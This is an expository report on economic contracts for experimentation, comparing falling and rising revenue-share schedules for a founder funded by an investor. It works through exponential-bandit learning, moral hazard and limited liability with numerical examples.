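# Dynamic contracts for experimentation: how a time-varying revenue share shapes an agent's exploration

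## Delegated learning and the share contract

A contract for experimentation is an agreement between a principal, who owns or pays for an uncertain project, and an agent, who tries to make it succeed. An investor who backs a start-up is a principal, and so is a company that gives a farmer untested seed and promises to buy the crop. The principal does not know in advance whether the project can work, and cannot watch the agent closely enough to tell how hard, or how sensibly, he is trying. But the principal can promise him a share of the proceeds that depends on when he succeeds. Economists have developed a theory of these contracts since the late 1990s, and their results conflict on how the share should change as time passes without success.

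An investor funds a founder whose product may be impossible to build. The founder has no money of his own, so she pays for development one month at a time, and at the end of each month the product either works or does not. If it does not, the founder may have had bad luck, the product may be impossible, or he may have spent the money on something else. Bergemann and Hege (1997) modeled this situation formally in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, and Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, trace the literature on contracting for experimentation back to that paper. Bergemann and Hege noted that, by common estimates at the time, investors managed to cash out of a fifth of start-ups or fewer, so how a contract handles failure matters. The same problem also arises outside venture capital. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2013), in *Contracts for Experimentation*,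 use the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, when nobody knows whether 10% is achievable and Netflix cannot see how much effort the firm puts in.

### The exponential bandit

The standard model of such a project is the exponential bandit. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in the simplest version a player repeatedly chooses between a safe machine with a known payout and a risky one that may be good or bad. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies several players who learn from one another's attempts. Its version of the risky machine, in which a good machine pays out at random moments and a bad one never pays, became the usual one. According to the paper's 2004 version, the model is called exponential because the wait for a good machine's first payout follows an exponential distribution, which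 describes waiting times when an event is equally likely at every moment.

Contract models often use separate periods and a single prize. The belief q is the probability that the project is good. A good project succeeds with probability p in each period the agent works. The project cannot succeed if it is bad or the agent does not work. Success is worth R and ends the project. A period of work costs k, in money or effort. Both parties start with the same belief, care only about expected amounts, and value a dollar next period at δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is at most 1. The agent receives a share s of R, and the principal keeps the remaining share, 1 − s.

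In a numerical example, the founder's project has R = 1, p = 0.2, k = 0.02 and an initial belief of 0.5, and the investor has money for five periods.

Suppose that he works for one period and fails. A good project fails with probability 1 − p and a bad one always fails, so the overall chance of a failure is q(1 − p) + (1 − q), or 1 − qp. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the new belief the part of that chance that comes from good projects:

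q' = q(1 − p)/(1 − qp)

Starting from a belief of 0.5, one failure lowers the belief to 0.4/0.9, or 0.444. The next three failures lower it to 0.390, 0.339 and 0.291. The arithmetic is easier in odds, because each failure multiplies q/(1 − q) by 1 − p, here 0.8.

The size of the fall depends on the belief before the failure. Subtracting q' from q gives a drop of p·q(1 − q)/(1 − qp). The product q(1 − q) peaks at one half and vanishes at 0 and 1, so the belief falls most when it starts near the middle. The denominator shifts the peak slightly, to 0.53 when p is 0.2. The founder's first failure lowers the belief by 5.6 percentage points. Had he and the investor started at 0.95, it would have lowered the belief by 1.2 points, and at 0.05 by about 1. A failure changes beliefs little at either extreme because people who are nearly sure of a project attribute it to bad luck, and people who have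 nearly given up already expected it.

Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) explain in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* that the model is easy to work with because the belief follows a known path until news arrives. While there is still a decision to make, every past attempt has failed, so the principal can infer the belief from the date alone, provided that the agent has been working. A share that varies with time therefore also varies with the belief. The known path also keeps the contracts short, so a complete share contract over five periods is a list of five numbers.

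### When to give up

Leave the founder out for a moment and suppose that the investor could do the work herself. One more period brings R with probability qp and costs k. It pays for itself as long as qpR is at least k, which means as long as the belief is at least

q* = k/(pR)

Looking further ahead does not change this. Failure only lowers the belief, so a period of work that is not worth its cost now would be worth even less after another failure. Success ends the project, so the good news cannot guide any later work. For the founder's project, q* is 0.10, and the belief first drops below that after the tenth failure. The project is therefore worth ten periods of work, but the investor can afford only five.

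Patience plays no part in the stopping rule, which may surprise readers who know other bandit problems. Those problems usually involve a conflict between exploration, trying what is uncertain in order to learn, and exploitation, working with what one already knows. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, illustrate it with the choice between a favorite restaurant and a new one. The new one may mean a worse meal tonight, but if it turns out to be better you can go back for years. In the model of Keller and colleagues, a good machine likewise keeps paying after its first success, so a player should go on trying it at beliefs where the next attempt, taken alone, loses money. With a single prize that reason disappears, and Halac and colleagues point out that the discount factor drops out of the stopping rule altogether. This form of the exponential bandit models how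 long to persist. It leaves out an agent whose attempts today widen what he can try tomorrow, and some of the disagreement about the share comes from models that include such an agent.

### What the founder must get

The investor observes only whether the founder succeeds. She cannot tell a month in which he worked honestly and failed from one in which he pocketed the money. This is moral hazard, in which the agent's hidden choice serves the agent and not the principal. Since success requires work, it is the only proof of work she can get. Bergemann and Hege conclude that the strongest incentive for a founder without wealth is a share of R if he succeeds and nothing if he does not.

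How large must the share be? Imagine that the project ends tonight whatever happens. If the founder works, he gets s·R with probability qp. If he does not, he is better off by k, either because he diverted the money or because he spared himself the effort. He works if s·q·p·R is at least k, so the smallest share that will do is

s = k/(q·p·R)

This is the one-period share. It rises as the belief falls, because a founder who thinks success is less likely needs a larger share of R to make the same work worthwhile. It equals q*/q, so at the stopping belief he would need all of R.

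| Period | Belief at the start | Chance of success if he works | One-period share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 0.444 | 8.9% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 0.390 | 7.8% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 0.339 | 6.8% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 0.291 | 5.8% | 34.4% |

Each rise in the share is a quarter larger than the one before it, even though the belief falls by less each time.

The quantity k can represent either diverted money or spared effort. These are equivalent within a single period but not over several, although Bergemann and Hege treat them as two descriptions of the same problem. A founder who can live on the investor's money gains k from every extra month the project lasts, even if he does no work, whereas a founder who only saves himself effort gains nothing from an extra month of idleness.

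### Why she does not just sell him the project

In theory, the investor could solve these problems completely by selling the founder the project. He would then own all of R and bear all of k, so he would work for exactly as long as the project was worth continuing. She would lose nothing, because she could set the price equal to the project's expected profit. Over five periods and without discounting, the founder's project succeeds with probability 0.336 and costs 0.084 on average, so she could charge 0.25 for it.

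Halac and colleagues prove in general that if the principal knows the agent's ability, she can charge him a fee at the start and promise him the full value of success at every date. The agent then experiments for the efficient length of time, and she keeps the entire surplus. They also show that this result no longer holds if only the agent knows his ability. Under such a sale, the founder's share is 100% throughout, so the principal doesn't have to decide how it should change over time.

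The founder, however, does not have 0.25. Most models in this literature therefore assume limited liability, under which the principal may pay the agent nothing but cannot make him pay. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* finds that capping the penalties a principal can impose changes which contract is in her interest, even when the agent is risk-neutral. Halac and colleagues add limited liability as an extension of their model, for the case without discounting in which the abler agent should persist longer. Every agent the principal sets to work then earns more than his cost. She never runs the project past its efficient end, because she would have to offer more than R for a late success and could no longer recover the loss through an upfront fee.

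Real contracts often fall in between. A publisher, for example, may ask for an advance back if the author does not deliver the book, so the author can lose what he has received but no more. Halac and colleagues suspect that this milder form of limited liability would lead to similar conclusions, though they have not proved it.

### How idling drives beliefs apart

The founder starts with no private information about the project, but he can gain an informational advantage by not working. If he idles in the first period, the investor, who assumes he worked, sees a failure and lowers her belief to 0.444. The founder knows that no work was done, so his belief stays at 0.50.

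If she now offers the one-period share for the second period, that share is 22.5%, just enough for an agent whose belief is 0.444. His belief is 0.50, so he would have worked for 20%. His expected pay from working is 0.225 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0225, and his cost is 0.02. The difference of 0.0025 is an information rent, pay above cost that he receives because he knows something she does not. Even after he starts to work, her belief accounts for one more failure than his for as long as the project runs, so every later one-period share is also a little more than he needs.

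None of this depends on the special features of the exponential bandit. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) allows any finite set of results, not just success and failure, and assumes that the agent is risk-averse and has no limited liability. It also assumes that results which point to hard work point to an easy job, so the principal cannot separate the two. An agent who secretly shirks therefore leaves the principal, on average, more pessimistic about the job than he is, and this gap earns him a rent at the next contract. *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation* (Bhaskar, 2012) had found that such a gap always benefits the agent, and that the principal has to offer stronger incentives to discourage him from creating it.

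The agent wants to look unlucky because the principal is learning about the project, and the worse she thinks it is, the more she must offer to keep someone working on it. In Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model, by contrast, employers are learning about a worker's talent and pay him more the more talented he seems, so he works hard to impress them.

### Whether to work and what to work on

So far, the only thing the founder has been able to hide is whether he works. But many founders work all hours, and their investors cannot judge whether they are working on the right thing.

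Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, builds a theory on this second kind of hidden choice, an idea he traces to Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991). His entrepreneur never wants to idle and, like the investor, wants success as soon as possible, but the two disagree about how to search for it. Because new approaches are costly to come up with, an entrepreneur who will receive only part of the prize opens too few of them and stays too long with each. In Wu's terms, the search has too little breadth (the number of approaches opened) for its depth (the effort each has received). A bigger share makes the entrepreneur search more broadly but leaves the investor with a smaller one.

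An agent may also have an easier way to produce what looks like success. Klein (2016), in *The importance of being honest*, lets the agent shirk, explore honestly, or use a known method to fake a result. Faking need not involve fraud, and in one interpretation from Klein's 2010 draft, it means that a worker hired to test a new production method quietly uses the old one. A generous reward for success is not enough to make the agent explore honestly, because the old method earns the reward too.

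The one-period share solves a much narrower problem than any of these. It is the share needed to get a founder to work rather than idle in the current period if no other periods followed. If the investor used the last column of the table as a contract, the founder would get 20% for succeeding at once and 34.4% for succeeding in the fifth period, and he would know every period's share before he started. Should the investor sign such a contract?

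## The case for a falling share when the agent can live off the project

The investor should not offer this rising-share contract if the founder can pocket the project's money. A founder who works in all five periods expects to earn 0.084, exactly as much as the money that passes through his hands. He does better by pocketing the money for three periods, while his share is low, and starting work in the fourth, when the investor's belief has fallen to 0.339 but his own is still 0.50. By then he has 0.060, and the two remaining attempts are worth another 0.057 to him. The investor pays for five attempts but gets only two, so her expected profit is 0.025 instead of the 0.169 she anticipated.

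The agent therefore has to receive more than the one-period share for an early success. Bergemann and Hege calculated how much more in their venture capital model, published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 1998.

### Success stops the money

In the model, the founder proposes a contract to venture capitalists who compete to fund him. If the project is good, its chance of success in a period is proportional to what he actually invests, up to a ceiling of k. Investing k gives a chance of p, investing half of k gives half of p, and anything above k is wasted. He keeps whatever he does not invest. Because of this proportionality, taking part of k is never better for him than both taking all of it and taking none, so a contract that deters him from taking all of k also deters him from taking part of it.

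Success ends the project and its funding, so a founder who succeeds in the first month collects his share but gives up four months of money he could have lived on. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, describe the project as offering him both a chance at one large prize and an income for as long as investors keep paying. His share of the prize has to make up for the income he loses by succeeding. It also has to make up for the optimism he loses if he tries and fails, because a founder who diverts the money keeps his original optimism while the investor becomes less optimistic.

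### Working back from the last period

The smallest share that keeps the founder honest depends on what he could earn later, so we calculate it backward from the end, ignoring discounting for now.

In period 5, the belief is 0.291 if the agent has worked throughout. This is the last period, so he has no reason to wait, and the one-period share of 34.4% is enough. He expects 0.02 whether he works or diverts.

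In period 4 the agent's belief is 0.339 and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.0677. If he diverts the money in period 4 and works in period 5, he gets 0.02 immediately. His belief is still 0.339 when period 5 begins, so a 34.4% share is worth 0.344 × 0.0677 = 0.0233 to him. His total from diverting is therefore 0.0433.

If he works in period 4 instead, he gets the share s with probability 0.0677. With probability 0.9323 he fails and goes on to period 5, which is then worth 0.02 to him. Working is therefore worth 0.0677s + 0.0186 to him. The two plans are equally good when s is 36.4%, and with any smaller share he would rather wait.

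The one-period share for period 4 was only 29.5%. Of the 6.9 points on top of it, 2.0 replace the money he would miss in period 5 if he succeeded now. The other 4.9 match what he would gain by reaching period 5 with his optimism intact. In symbols, with q for the belief in the second-to-last period and the discount factor δ put back,

s = k/(qpR) + δk/R + δ(k/R)·((1 − q)/q)/(1 − p)

The contract only has to deter a delay of one period at a time, because a founder who diverts once then goes back to work. The later shares are just large enough to make a founder with the lower belief work, and a founder who has skipped a period has a higher belief, which makes the same shares more attractive.

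### The general formula and its three costs

Repeating the step for earlier periods gives a formula for any horizon. With n periods left, counting the current one, the smallest sufficient share is

s = k(1 − p)/(pqR) + (k/R)·(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) + (k/R)·((1 − q)/q)·(1 − (δ/(1 − p))ⁿ)/(1 − δ/(1 − p))

The long fraction in the middle term is the sum 1 + δ + δ² + …, with n entries, and equals n when there is no discounting. The one in the last term is the same sum with δ/(1 − p) in place of δ. In the founder's first period, q is 0.5 and n is 5. Without discounting, the three terms are 0.160, 0.100 and 0.164, which add up to a share of 42.4%.

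Bergemann and Hege divide the share into three agency costs, which the investor pays because she cannot see what the founder does.

The static cost is the one-period share, which the principal would owe even if the project ended after this period. The intertemporal cost is what she would have to add if she could observe the founder's belief but could not stop him from delaying the work. It depends on how many periods are left, not on how promising the project looks. The informational cost is what she pays because the founder controls what anyone learns. It is larger when each attempt reveals more and when more attempts remain.

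The three terms of the formula do not match these costs one for one, because each of the two sums begins with an entry for the current period. Those opening entries, added to the first term, make up the one-period share. With that adjustment, the founder's contract looks like this:

| Period | Static cost | Intertemporal cost | Informational cost | Share, δ = 1 | Share, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
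| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 14.4% | 42.4% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 6.0% | 11.9% | 40.4% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 25.6% | 4.0% | 8.8% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 36.4% | 35.7% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

(The three costs are for the case without discounting.)

The static and informational costs add up to 34.4% in every row. As the project looks worse, the founder needs a larger share to make an attempt worthwhile, but he also has less to gain from staying optimistic. Without discounting, these two changes cancel exactly. The share falls only because the intertemporal cost drops by k/R, or two percentage points, each period.

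The founder can work now and divert next month, or divert now and work next month. Both plans contain one attempt, with the same chance of success, and both leave him with the same belief afterwards. But if he works first and succeeds, he never receives the second month's k. He will work first only if early success pays him k more than late success, so the share has to fall by k/R a month. This reason does not apply when the agent is tempted to save effort and there is no money to divert. In a benchmark case in Li's *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), shirking still preserves the agent's optimism and he still needs a bonus above the one-period level, but without discounting that bonus is constant.

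Bergemann and Hege also interpret the share as the value of an option. In every period the founder can put off the work, keep the money and try later. He loses this option if he works and succeeds, so his reward has to be worth as much as the option was. Financial options are worth more when they have longer to run and when the price of the underlying asset is more volatile. Here the time to run is the number of funded periods left, and the counterpart of volatility is p, which governs how far one attempt can move beliefs. As the end of the funding approaches, the founder has less time to use the option, so he needs to be paid less for giving it up.

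### What impatience changes

A founder who discounts the future is less tempted to wait, so the investor can pay him less for early success. The comparison of working now with working next month gives the share in one line:

share now = (1 − δ) × one-period share now + δ × (next share + k/R)

With δ at 0.9, the share in period 5 is still 34.4%. For period 4, the rule gives 0.1 × 29.5% plus 0.9 × 36.4%, which is 35.7%. For period 3, it gives 0.1 × 25.6% plus 0.9 × 37.7%, which is 36.5%. The same rule gives 36.9% for period 2 and 37.0% for period 1. The share still falls over time, but very slowly at first, and the founder's starting share is more than five points lower than if he were perfectly patient.

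If the founder is still less patient, with δ = 0.8, his share rises before it falls. The five shares are 32.7%, 33.9%, 34.8%, 35.0% and 34.4%. Bergemann and Hege prove that the share can change direction at most once, and only from rising to falling. If δ is close enough to 1, the share falls throughout. The founder's expected share, q·s, falls over time in every case.

In their introduction they make a stronger prediction, that the share decreases towards the end. This also requires some patience, because the formula implies that the share falls going into the last period only if δ is greater than the probability, at that date, that the project is bad. In the founder's project, δ must be above 0.71, and at 0.5 his share would rise throughout. Few people discount next month by 30%, so a falling share is to be expected with monthly funding, though perhaps not with periods of several years.

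Their own example runs for 50 months, with an initial belief of 0.8, a 4% monthly chance of success if the project is good, a prize of 150 times the monthly outlay, and δ of 0.99. The founder's share falls from roughly two thirds to a little under half. They compare this to how successive financing rounds dilute founders' stakes, although new money dilutes existing owners whatever the incentives are.

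### How long the funding lasts

The investor has to recover her outlay from whatever the founder does not get, and this limits how long anyone will fund him.

Suppose first that the two sign a new contract every period. Competition among investors holds each one to zero profit, so her part of the expected proceeds, (1 − s)·q·p·R, has to equal k. The founder's part, s·q·p·R, has to be at least k or he will take the money. Together they need q·p·R to be at least 2k. One k repays the investor, and the other keeps the founder from helping himself to hers. Funding therefore stops when the belief reaches

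2k/(pR)

which is twice the efficient stopping belief. For the founder's project that is 0.20 instead of 0.10. If the investor were not limited to five periods, ten would be efficient, and contracts of this kind would pay for seven.

A long contract can do better because the investor only has to break even over its whole length. She uses profits from the early periods, when success is likely, to cover losses in the late ones. In the founder's project, without discounting or a limit on funds, the investor can pay for eight full periods at the smallest sufficient shares. The founder's share starts at 71.7% and falls by two points a period to 57.7%. In the first period, the investor expects 0.028 back on an outlay of 0.020. In the eighth, she expects only 0.015 back and loses money, but her expected profit over all eight periods is still 0.016.

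A ninth full period would leave her 0.048 worse off. The attempt would add 0.005 to the project's expected value, since the belief is still 0.144. But it would also give the founder one more month to wait for, which would raise his share in all the earlier months and increase the smallest pay that keeps him honest by 0.070. The project ends early although both sides know that another attempt would be worth more than it costs. Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, call this a dynamic agency cost, meaning that the more the agent stands to receive after a failure, the more it costs to motivate him today.

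The eight periods depend on investors competing and the founder keeping whatever surplus is left. An investor with no rivals would stop sooner, before spending all her money, because four periods at the smallest sufficient shares leave her 0.128 and five leave her only 0.120.

Releasing the money more slowly would not help. If the investor spreads the same total over more periods, the founder has more occasions to delay, and she has to pay him for each of them. Bergemann and Hege find that she should fund the project at the full rate until she stops. A larger R lengthens the contract that investors will accept, but it also lengthens the efficient search, so better projects do not necessarily close the gap between the two. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the contract may remain shorter than the efficient search however large R becomes.

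The advantage of long contracts is less general than the example suggests, where the founder gets eight periods under a long contract and seven under one-period contracts. The rule that one-period contracts stop at twice the efficient belief assumes that the founder never expects another contract. Bergemann and Hege drop that assumption in their 2001 paper, because a founder who can come back for more money next month has the same reason to delay as one with a long contract. Even if the rule holds, a long contract can end before the belief falls to twice the efficient level. If the monthly outlay in the example is raised to 0.08 and the initial belief to 0.9, one-period contracts would last four periods under the rule, while a long contract could fund only two full periods.

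The 1997 version deals with such projects by replacing the founder. A manager who knows he will leave after one period has no later income to protect, so he works for the one-period share. Once the founder has received his part of the project's value, the best policy is to hire a new manager every period and continue until the belief falls to twice the efficient level. This assumes that new managers are as good as the founder and that replacing them costs nothing.

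If the investor can pay to check where the money went, she should do so near the end of the contract. She owes the founder no share in a month when she checks, so he has no reason to prolong the project to reach that month, and she can lower his share in every month before it. A late check therefore lowers his share in more months than an early one. She may also never have to pay for it, since the project may succeed first.

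Milestones work in a similar way. If the founder has to show a prototype before he gets more money, he cannot neglect the current months and still count on the later ones. Each stage becomes a short project with a short stream of income to protect. Bergemann and Hege suggest this extension without fully solving it, but they argue that staged financing would be the best arrangement whenever a project produces intermediate results that both sides can verify.

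### When a failed project is still worth something

The model so far assumes that an abandoned project is worth nothing. Many real projects leave behind equipment, patents or half-finished work that someone will buy. Bergemann and Hege add a liquidation value L, which the parties collect if they abandon the project. They assume L does not depend on whether the founder worked, so it carries no information about his effort.

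Ordinary shares would weaken the founder's incentives because they would give him a fraction of whatever the company is worth, including its liquidation value L if the project fails. Let L be 0.10. In the last period, a founder who holds a fraction A of the company gains A(R − L) from success over failure, and he works if q·p·A·(R − L) is at least k. So A has to be 38.2%, up from 34.4%. The larger effect is on earlier periods. If he diverts the money in the last period, he now gets 0.038 from the liquidation as well as 0.020 in cash, so that period is worth 0.058 to him instead of 0.020. He has more to wait for, so his share has to rise in every earlier period too.

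The remedy is to give the founder none of the liquidation value L. Suppose the investor holds senior debt of 0.10 alongside her shares. If the project fails, she takes all of L. If it succeeds, she is first repaid 0.10, and the founder's 38.2% of the remaining 0.90 is 34.4% of R. He holds the same fraction of the equity as before, but he gets nothing if the project fails, and the last period is again worth 0.020 to him.

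Convertible preferred stock has the same effect in a single security. It gives the investor a fixed claim that ranks ahead of the ordinary shares and the right to exchange that claim for ordinary shares. She keeps the fixed claim and takes L if the project fails, and converts to receive her share, 1 − s, if it succeeds. If she held only debt, she might liquidate too soon, since she would collect all of L but little of the gain from continuing.

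Plain equity is worse than these arrangements exactly when funding would end too early under it. If the surplus is enough to fund the search to the efficient stopping point anyway, the extra pay only moves money to the founder, who would have received it in a competitive market. If money is short, any part of L that goes to the founder shortens the search.

Chicago Booth's *Bargaining Power* describes work by Kaplan and Strömberg, who found that venture capitalists used convertible preferred stock in 204 of 213 financing rounds. This agrees with the model but is weak evidence for it, because investors also use a separate class of stock to secure rights over the board and liquidation, and they would want those rights even if founders never diverted money.

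## The case for a rising share when failure makes the agent pessimistic

The founder's share fell over time because success cut off money that he could have pocketed. Now suppose that the investor gives him no money and he works at home on his own computer. Here k is the effort that a period of work takes. If he idles, he saves that effort and gains nothing else. The project still has five periods, but the limit is now a deadline unrelated to the investor's funds.

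Halac and colleagues study this case and find that the share rises over time. Their principal commits at the start to a bonus for success at each date, and she can charge the agent a fee when he signs. The agent may also know how able he is when the principal does not. We can set aside the fee and what she knows about his ability for now, because neither changes the smallest share that keeps a given agent working.

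### Working today or tomorrow

In period 5, the one-period share of 34.4% is enough, as before. In period 4, the investor has to keep the founder from putting off the work. He could work in period 4 and rest in period 5, or the other way round. As in the case of diverted money, the chance of success is q·p either way, where q is his belief when period 4 begins. The plans are equally good for him when

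q·p·R × (share now) − k = δ × (q·p·R × (next share) − k)

Dividing by q·p·R and rearranging gives

share now = (1 − δ) × one-period share now + δ × next share

The share for period 5 leaves the founder indifferent between working and resting in that period if he has failed in period 4. Working in both periods, as the investor wants, is therefore worth exactly as much to him as working in period 4 and then resting, which is why the comparison can use two plans in which he rests. The same argument applies to period 3, then 2, then 1. As before, a founder who has skipped a period is more eager to work afterwards.

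Halac and colleagues prove that the last bonus is c/(βλ) and that each earlier bonus is (1 − δ)c/(βλ) plus δ times the next one. Their prize is worth 1, and their c, λ and β are the k, p and q used here, so their rule is the same as the one in this report.

| Period | One-period share | Share, δ = 0.5 | Share, δ = 0.9 | Share, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.0% | 34.4% |
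| 3 | 25.6% | 28.8% | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 29.5% | 32.0% | 33.9% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

The contract's share in each period is a weighted average of that period's one-period share and all the later ones. With δ at 0.9, the weights in period 1 are 10% on the current one-period share, 9% on the next, and 66% on the last. One-period shares rise because failure makes the founder more pessimistic, so the average also rises as the smaller, early ones drop out. If everyone knew that the project was good, failure would not cause pessimism, and the one-period share and the contract's share would both be 10% in every period.

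The contract's share rises much more gently than the one-period shares. If the investor offered the one-period shares, a founder with a δ of 0.9 would rest for three periods and work in the last two. That plan is worth 0.013 to him, while working throughout would only cover his effort. The rule raises the early shares until he gains nothing by waiting. Under it, an attempt in period 1 is worth 0.0108 to him, net of effort. The same attempt in period 2 would be worth 0.0120, which is also 0.0108 in period 1 when discounted by δ.

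So the more impatient the founder is, the faster the share can rise. If he does not discount the future at all, he loses nothing by waiting, and any rise would make him wait. Every share then has to equal the final one, 34.4%. If δ is close to zero, he gives almost no weight to the future, and the one-period shares would be enough.

### Hiding a success

A rising share might also tempt a founder to hide an early success. If he alone can see that the product works in period 1, he could wait until period 5 to announce it and get a larger share.

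The agent would lose by delaying the report of a success to collect a higher share. Under the rule, today's share exceeds the discounted value of tomorrow's by (1 − δ) times the one-period share. With δ at 0.9, a success in period 1 brings 30.8%, while 32.0% a period later is worth 28.8% today. Halac, Kartik and Liu, in *Supplementary Appendix for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”*, prove that their contracts remain optimal when only the agent observes success, provided he can verify it when he chooses to disclose it.

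In Li's model, where the agent privately makes intermediate findings on the way to success, the best contract can include a rising bonus even without discounting. Li shows that this contract fails if the agent can also hide success, because without discounting he would hide an early success until the bonus peaked.

### Selling the project and buying back the result

With δ at 0.9, working for all five periods at these shares is worth 0.023 to the founder, net of his effort. The investor can charge him that amount at the start. She then in effect sells him the project for 0.023 and commits to buying back a success at a price that rises from 0.308 in the first period to 0.344 in the last.

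Halac and colleagues compare this with contract farming, in which a company sells a farmer seed or fertilizer and agrees in advance on a price for the crop. The comparison supports the general form of the contract, but they leave it to future field experiments to test whether the agreed prices rise with the date of success, as the theory requires.

The investor could also pay the founder 0.285 at the start and collect a payment from him after each failure. He pays 0.020 if he fails in period 1, then 0.0225, 0.0256 and 0.0295 after the next three failures, and 0.344 if he fails in period 5 as well. The payments end once he succeeds. Each payment before the last is (1 − δ) times the one-period share. The last is the whole one-period share, because he has no later payments to avoid by succeeding.

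The two contracts match in the present value they give the founder for a success at each date and for no success. Only these values affect his choices, so any contract in this model can take either form. Without discounting, every penalty except the last disappears, leaving an advance, like an author's, that he must repay if he misses the deadline.

The forms do differ if the founder can leave. A founder who has received 0.285 and faces only penalties would leave at once if the law let him. Under the buy-back contract, he has already paid, and staying is never worse for him than leaving.

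### Why she pays no more than she must

If the founder had savings and the investor knew his ability, she could sell him the project with no buy-back, and this arrangement would be unnecessary. When she does not know his ability, she has a reason to keep the shares at the minimum.

Suppose a good project has a 25% chance of succeeding in each period an able founder works on it, and a 20% chance if the founder is less able. Each founder knows his own ability. The investor offers two contracts and lets the founder choose.

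If she offers the less able founder the rising shares for a fee of 0.023, he breaks even. An able founder would succeed sooner and more often under the same contract, so it is worth 0.039 to him before the fee and 0.016 after it. His own contract has to give him at least this 0.016, his information rent, or he will pretend to be less able.

Higher shares in the less able founder's contract would increase this rent. She could raise the fee by as much as the less able founder gained, but the able founder would gain more, because he is more likely to collect. For this reason, Halac and colleagues find, the less able founder's shares must leave him just willing to work at every date. Except in knife-edge cases, only one schedule of bonuses does this.

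The able founder's contract has no such constraint, because no one would use it to pass as less able. It only has to be unattractive to the less able founder, and an outright sale can achieve that. Over five periods, the whole project is worth 0.263 to the able founder and 0.218 to the less able one. At a price of about 0.247, the able founder keeps his 0.016 and the less able one stays away. The rising-share result therefore applies only to the less able founder's contract, and a principal who follows the theory may well give her best agents a constant share.

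### Who stops too early

Each period in the less able founder's contract gives the project another chance if he is running it, but also makes his contract more attractive to the able founder. The fifth period adds 0.0176 to the project's expected value if the founder is less able, and 0.0018 to the founder's rent if he is able. The investor will cut the fifth period if able founders make up more than about 91% of the pool. Above 94%, she will not hire less able founders at all.

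The cut can be much larger when attempts barely cover their cost. Halac and colleagues give an example in which an attempt costs 0.06 and a good project succeeds with probability 10% or 12% a period, depending on the agent's ability. The less able agents stop one period too early if 30% of agents are able, and 14 periods too early if 70% are. The able agent always works for the efficient length of time, since shortening his contract would waste value without reducing his rent.

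A pool with more able founders can therefore produce fewer successes. With 90% able founders in the five-period project, the investor keeps everyone working to the deadline, and 37.7% of projects succeed. With 95%, she turns away the less able founders, and the success rate falls to 36.2%. Halac and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain why farmers in poor countries adopt new technology so slowly, but they do not test this.

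This distortion arises only when both ability and effort are hidden. If the investor could see the founder work, she could pay him k for each period he worked and nothing for success. Neither type of founder would then gain by imitating the other, and both would work for the efficient length of time. In their 2013 slides, Halac and colleagues describe another way to separate the two types when effort is visible. The less able founder's contract can charge him for succeeding, which deters anyone who expects to succeed often.

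Hidden effort rules that out, because an agent who has to pay when he succeeds will not work. It also lets the able founder copy the less able one. If he works in each period with probability four fifths, his chance of success on a good project is 20%, the same as the less able founder's, and he spends less effort. He can therefore never do worse than the less able founder under the same contract.

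Learning also matters. When failure makes people more pessimistic about the project, the less able founder's late attempts lose value, and the investor gives those up. If everyone knew that the project was good, his attempts would be worth as much in the last period as in the first. The rent added by each further period would shrink faster than the chance of reaching that period, because an able founder would probably have succeeded by then. Halac and colleagues show that the investor would then either let the less able founder work to the deadline or not hire him.

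The less able agent earns no rent in their model, but this result depends on the task. In *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026), the agent first runs experiments to learn what a project will cost and then carries it out. He privately knows how likely the cost is to be low. In that setting, even the pessimistic agent can gain by misrepresenting what he knows and shirking on the experiments.

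### When the able agent should give up first

It seems natural that an abler founder should persist for longer. For a given belief his attempts are worth more, but he also learns more from each failure, and the second effect can win. With the cost and initial belief of the founder's project, and no deadline, the efficient number of periods first rises with ability and then falls:

| Chance of success per period, if the project is good | Efficient number of periods |
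|---|---|
| 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 25% | 9 |
| 30% | 8 |

This limits the cases for which the rising share has been established. With discounting, Halac and colleagues derive it only for projects on which the able agent should persist longer than the less able one. Their proof relies on the able agent being more likely to succeed at every date in the less able agent's contract, if both have worked and failed until then. The founder's project meets this condition only because of its deadline. In period 5, the chance of success is 6.0% for the able founder and 5.8% for the less able one, but in period 6 it would be 4.8% for the able founder and 4.9% for the less able one.

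Once the order reverses, an able founder who takes the wrong contract may prefer to rest in some periods, and it is hard to say which. In a three-period example by Halac and colleagues, he may work in the first and third periods but rest in the second. They solve such projects only for agents who do not discount, and the less able agent's share is then constant. Their paper leaves open what path the share should follow when he discounts. The case for a rising share is stronger for long shots and for work that is costly relative to its chance of success, because on those projects the more able agent is also the more persistent one.

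### A founder who cannot pay the fee

The founder in the example cannot pay even 0.023. Halac and colleagues extend their model to limited liability, without discounting, and find that the principal can give the less able agent a constant share, equal to the one-period share at the date he stops. Both types of agent may then stop too early, and the less able one never works longer than the able one. On its own, this theorem does not support a rising share.

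A founder who cannot pay the fee keeps the 0.023, but the rule for setting the shares does not change. Each share is still the smallest that makes him work, given the later ones, and raising a later share would only force the principal to raise the earlier ones. If she wants five periods of work from him, the rising schedule is the cheapest way to get them, whether or not she knows his ability.

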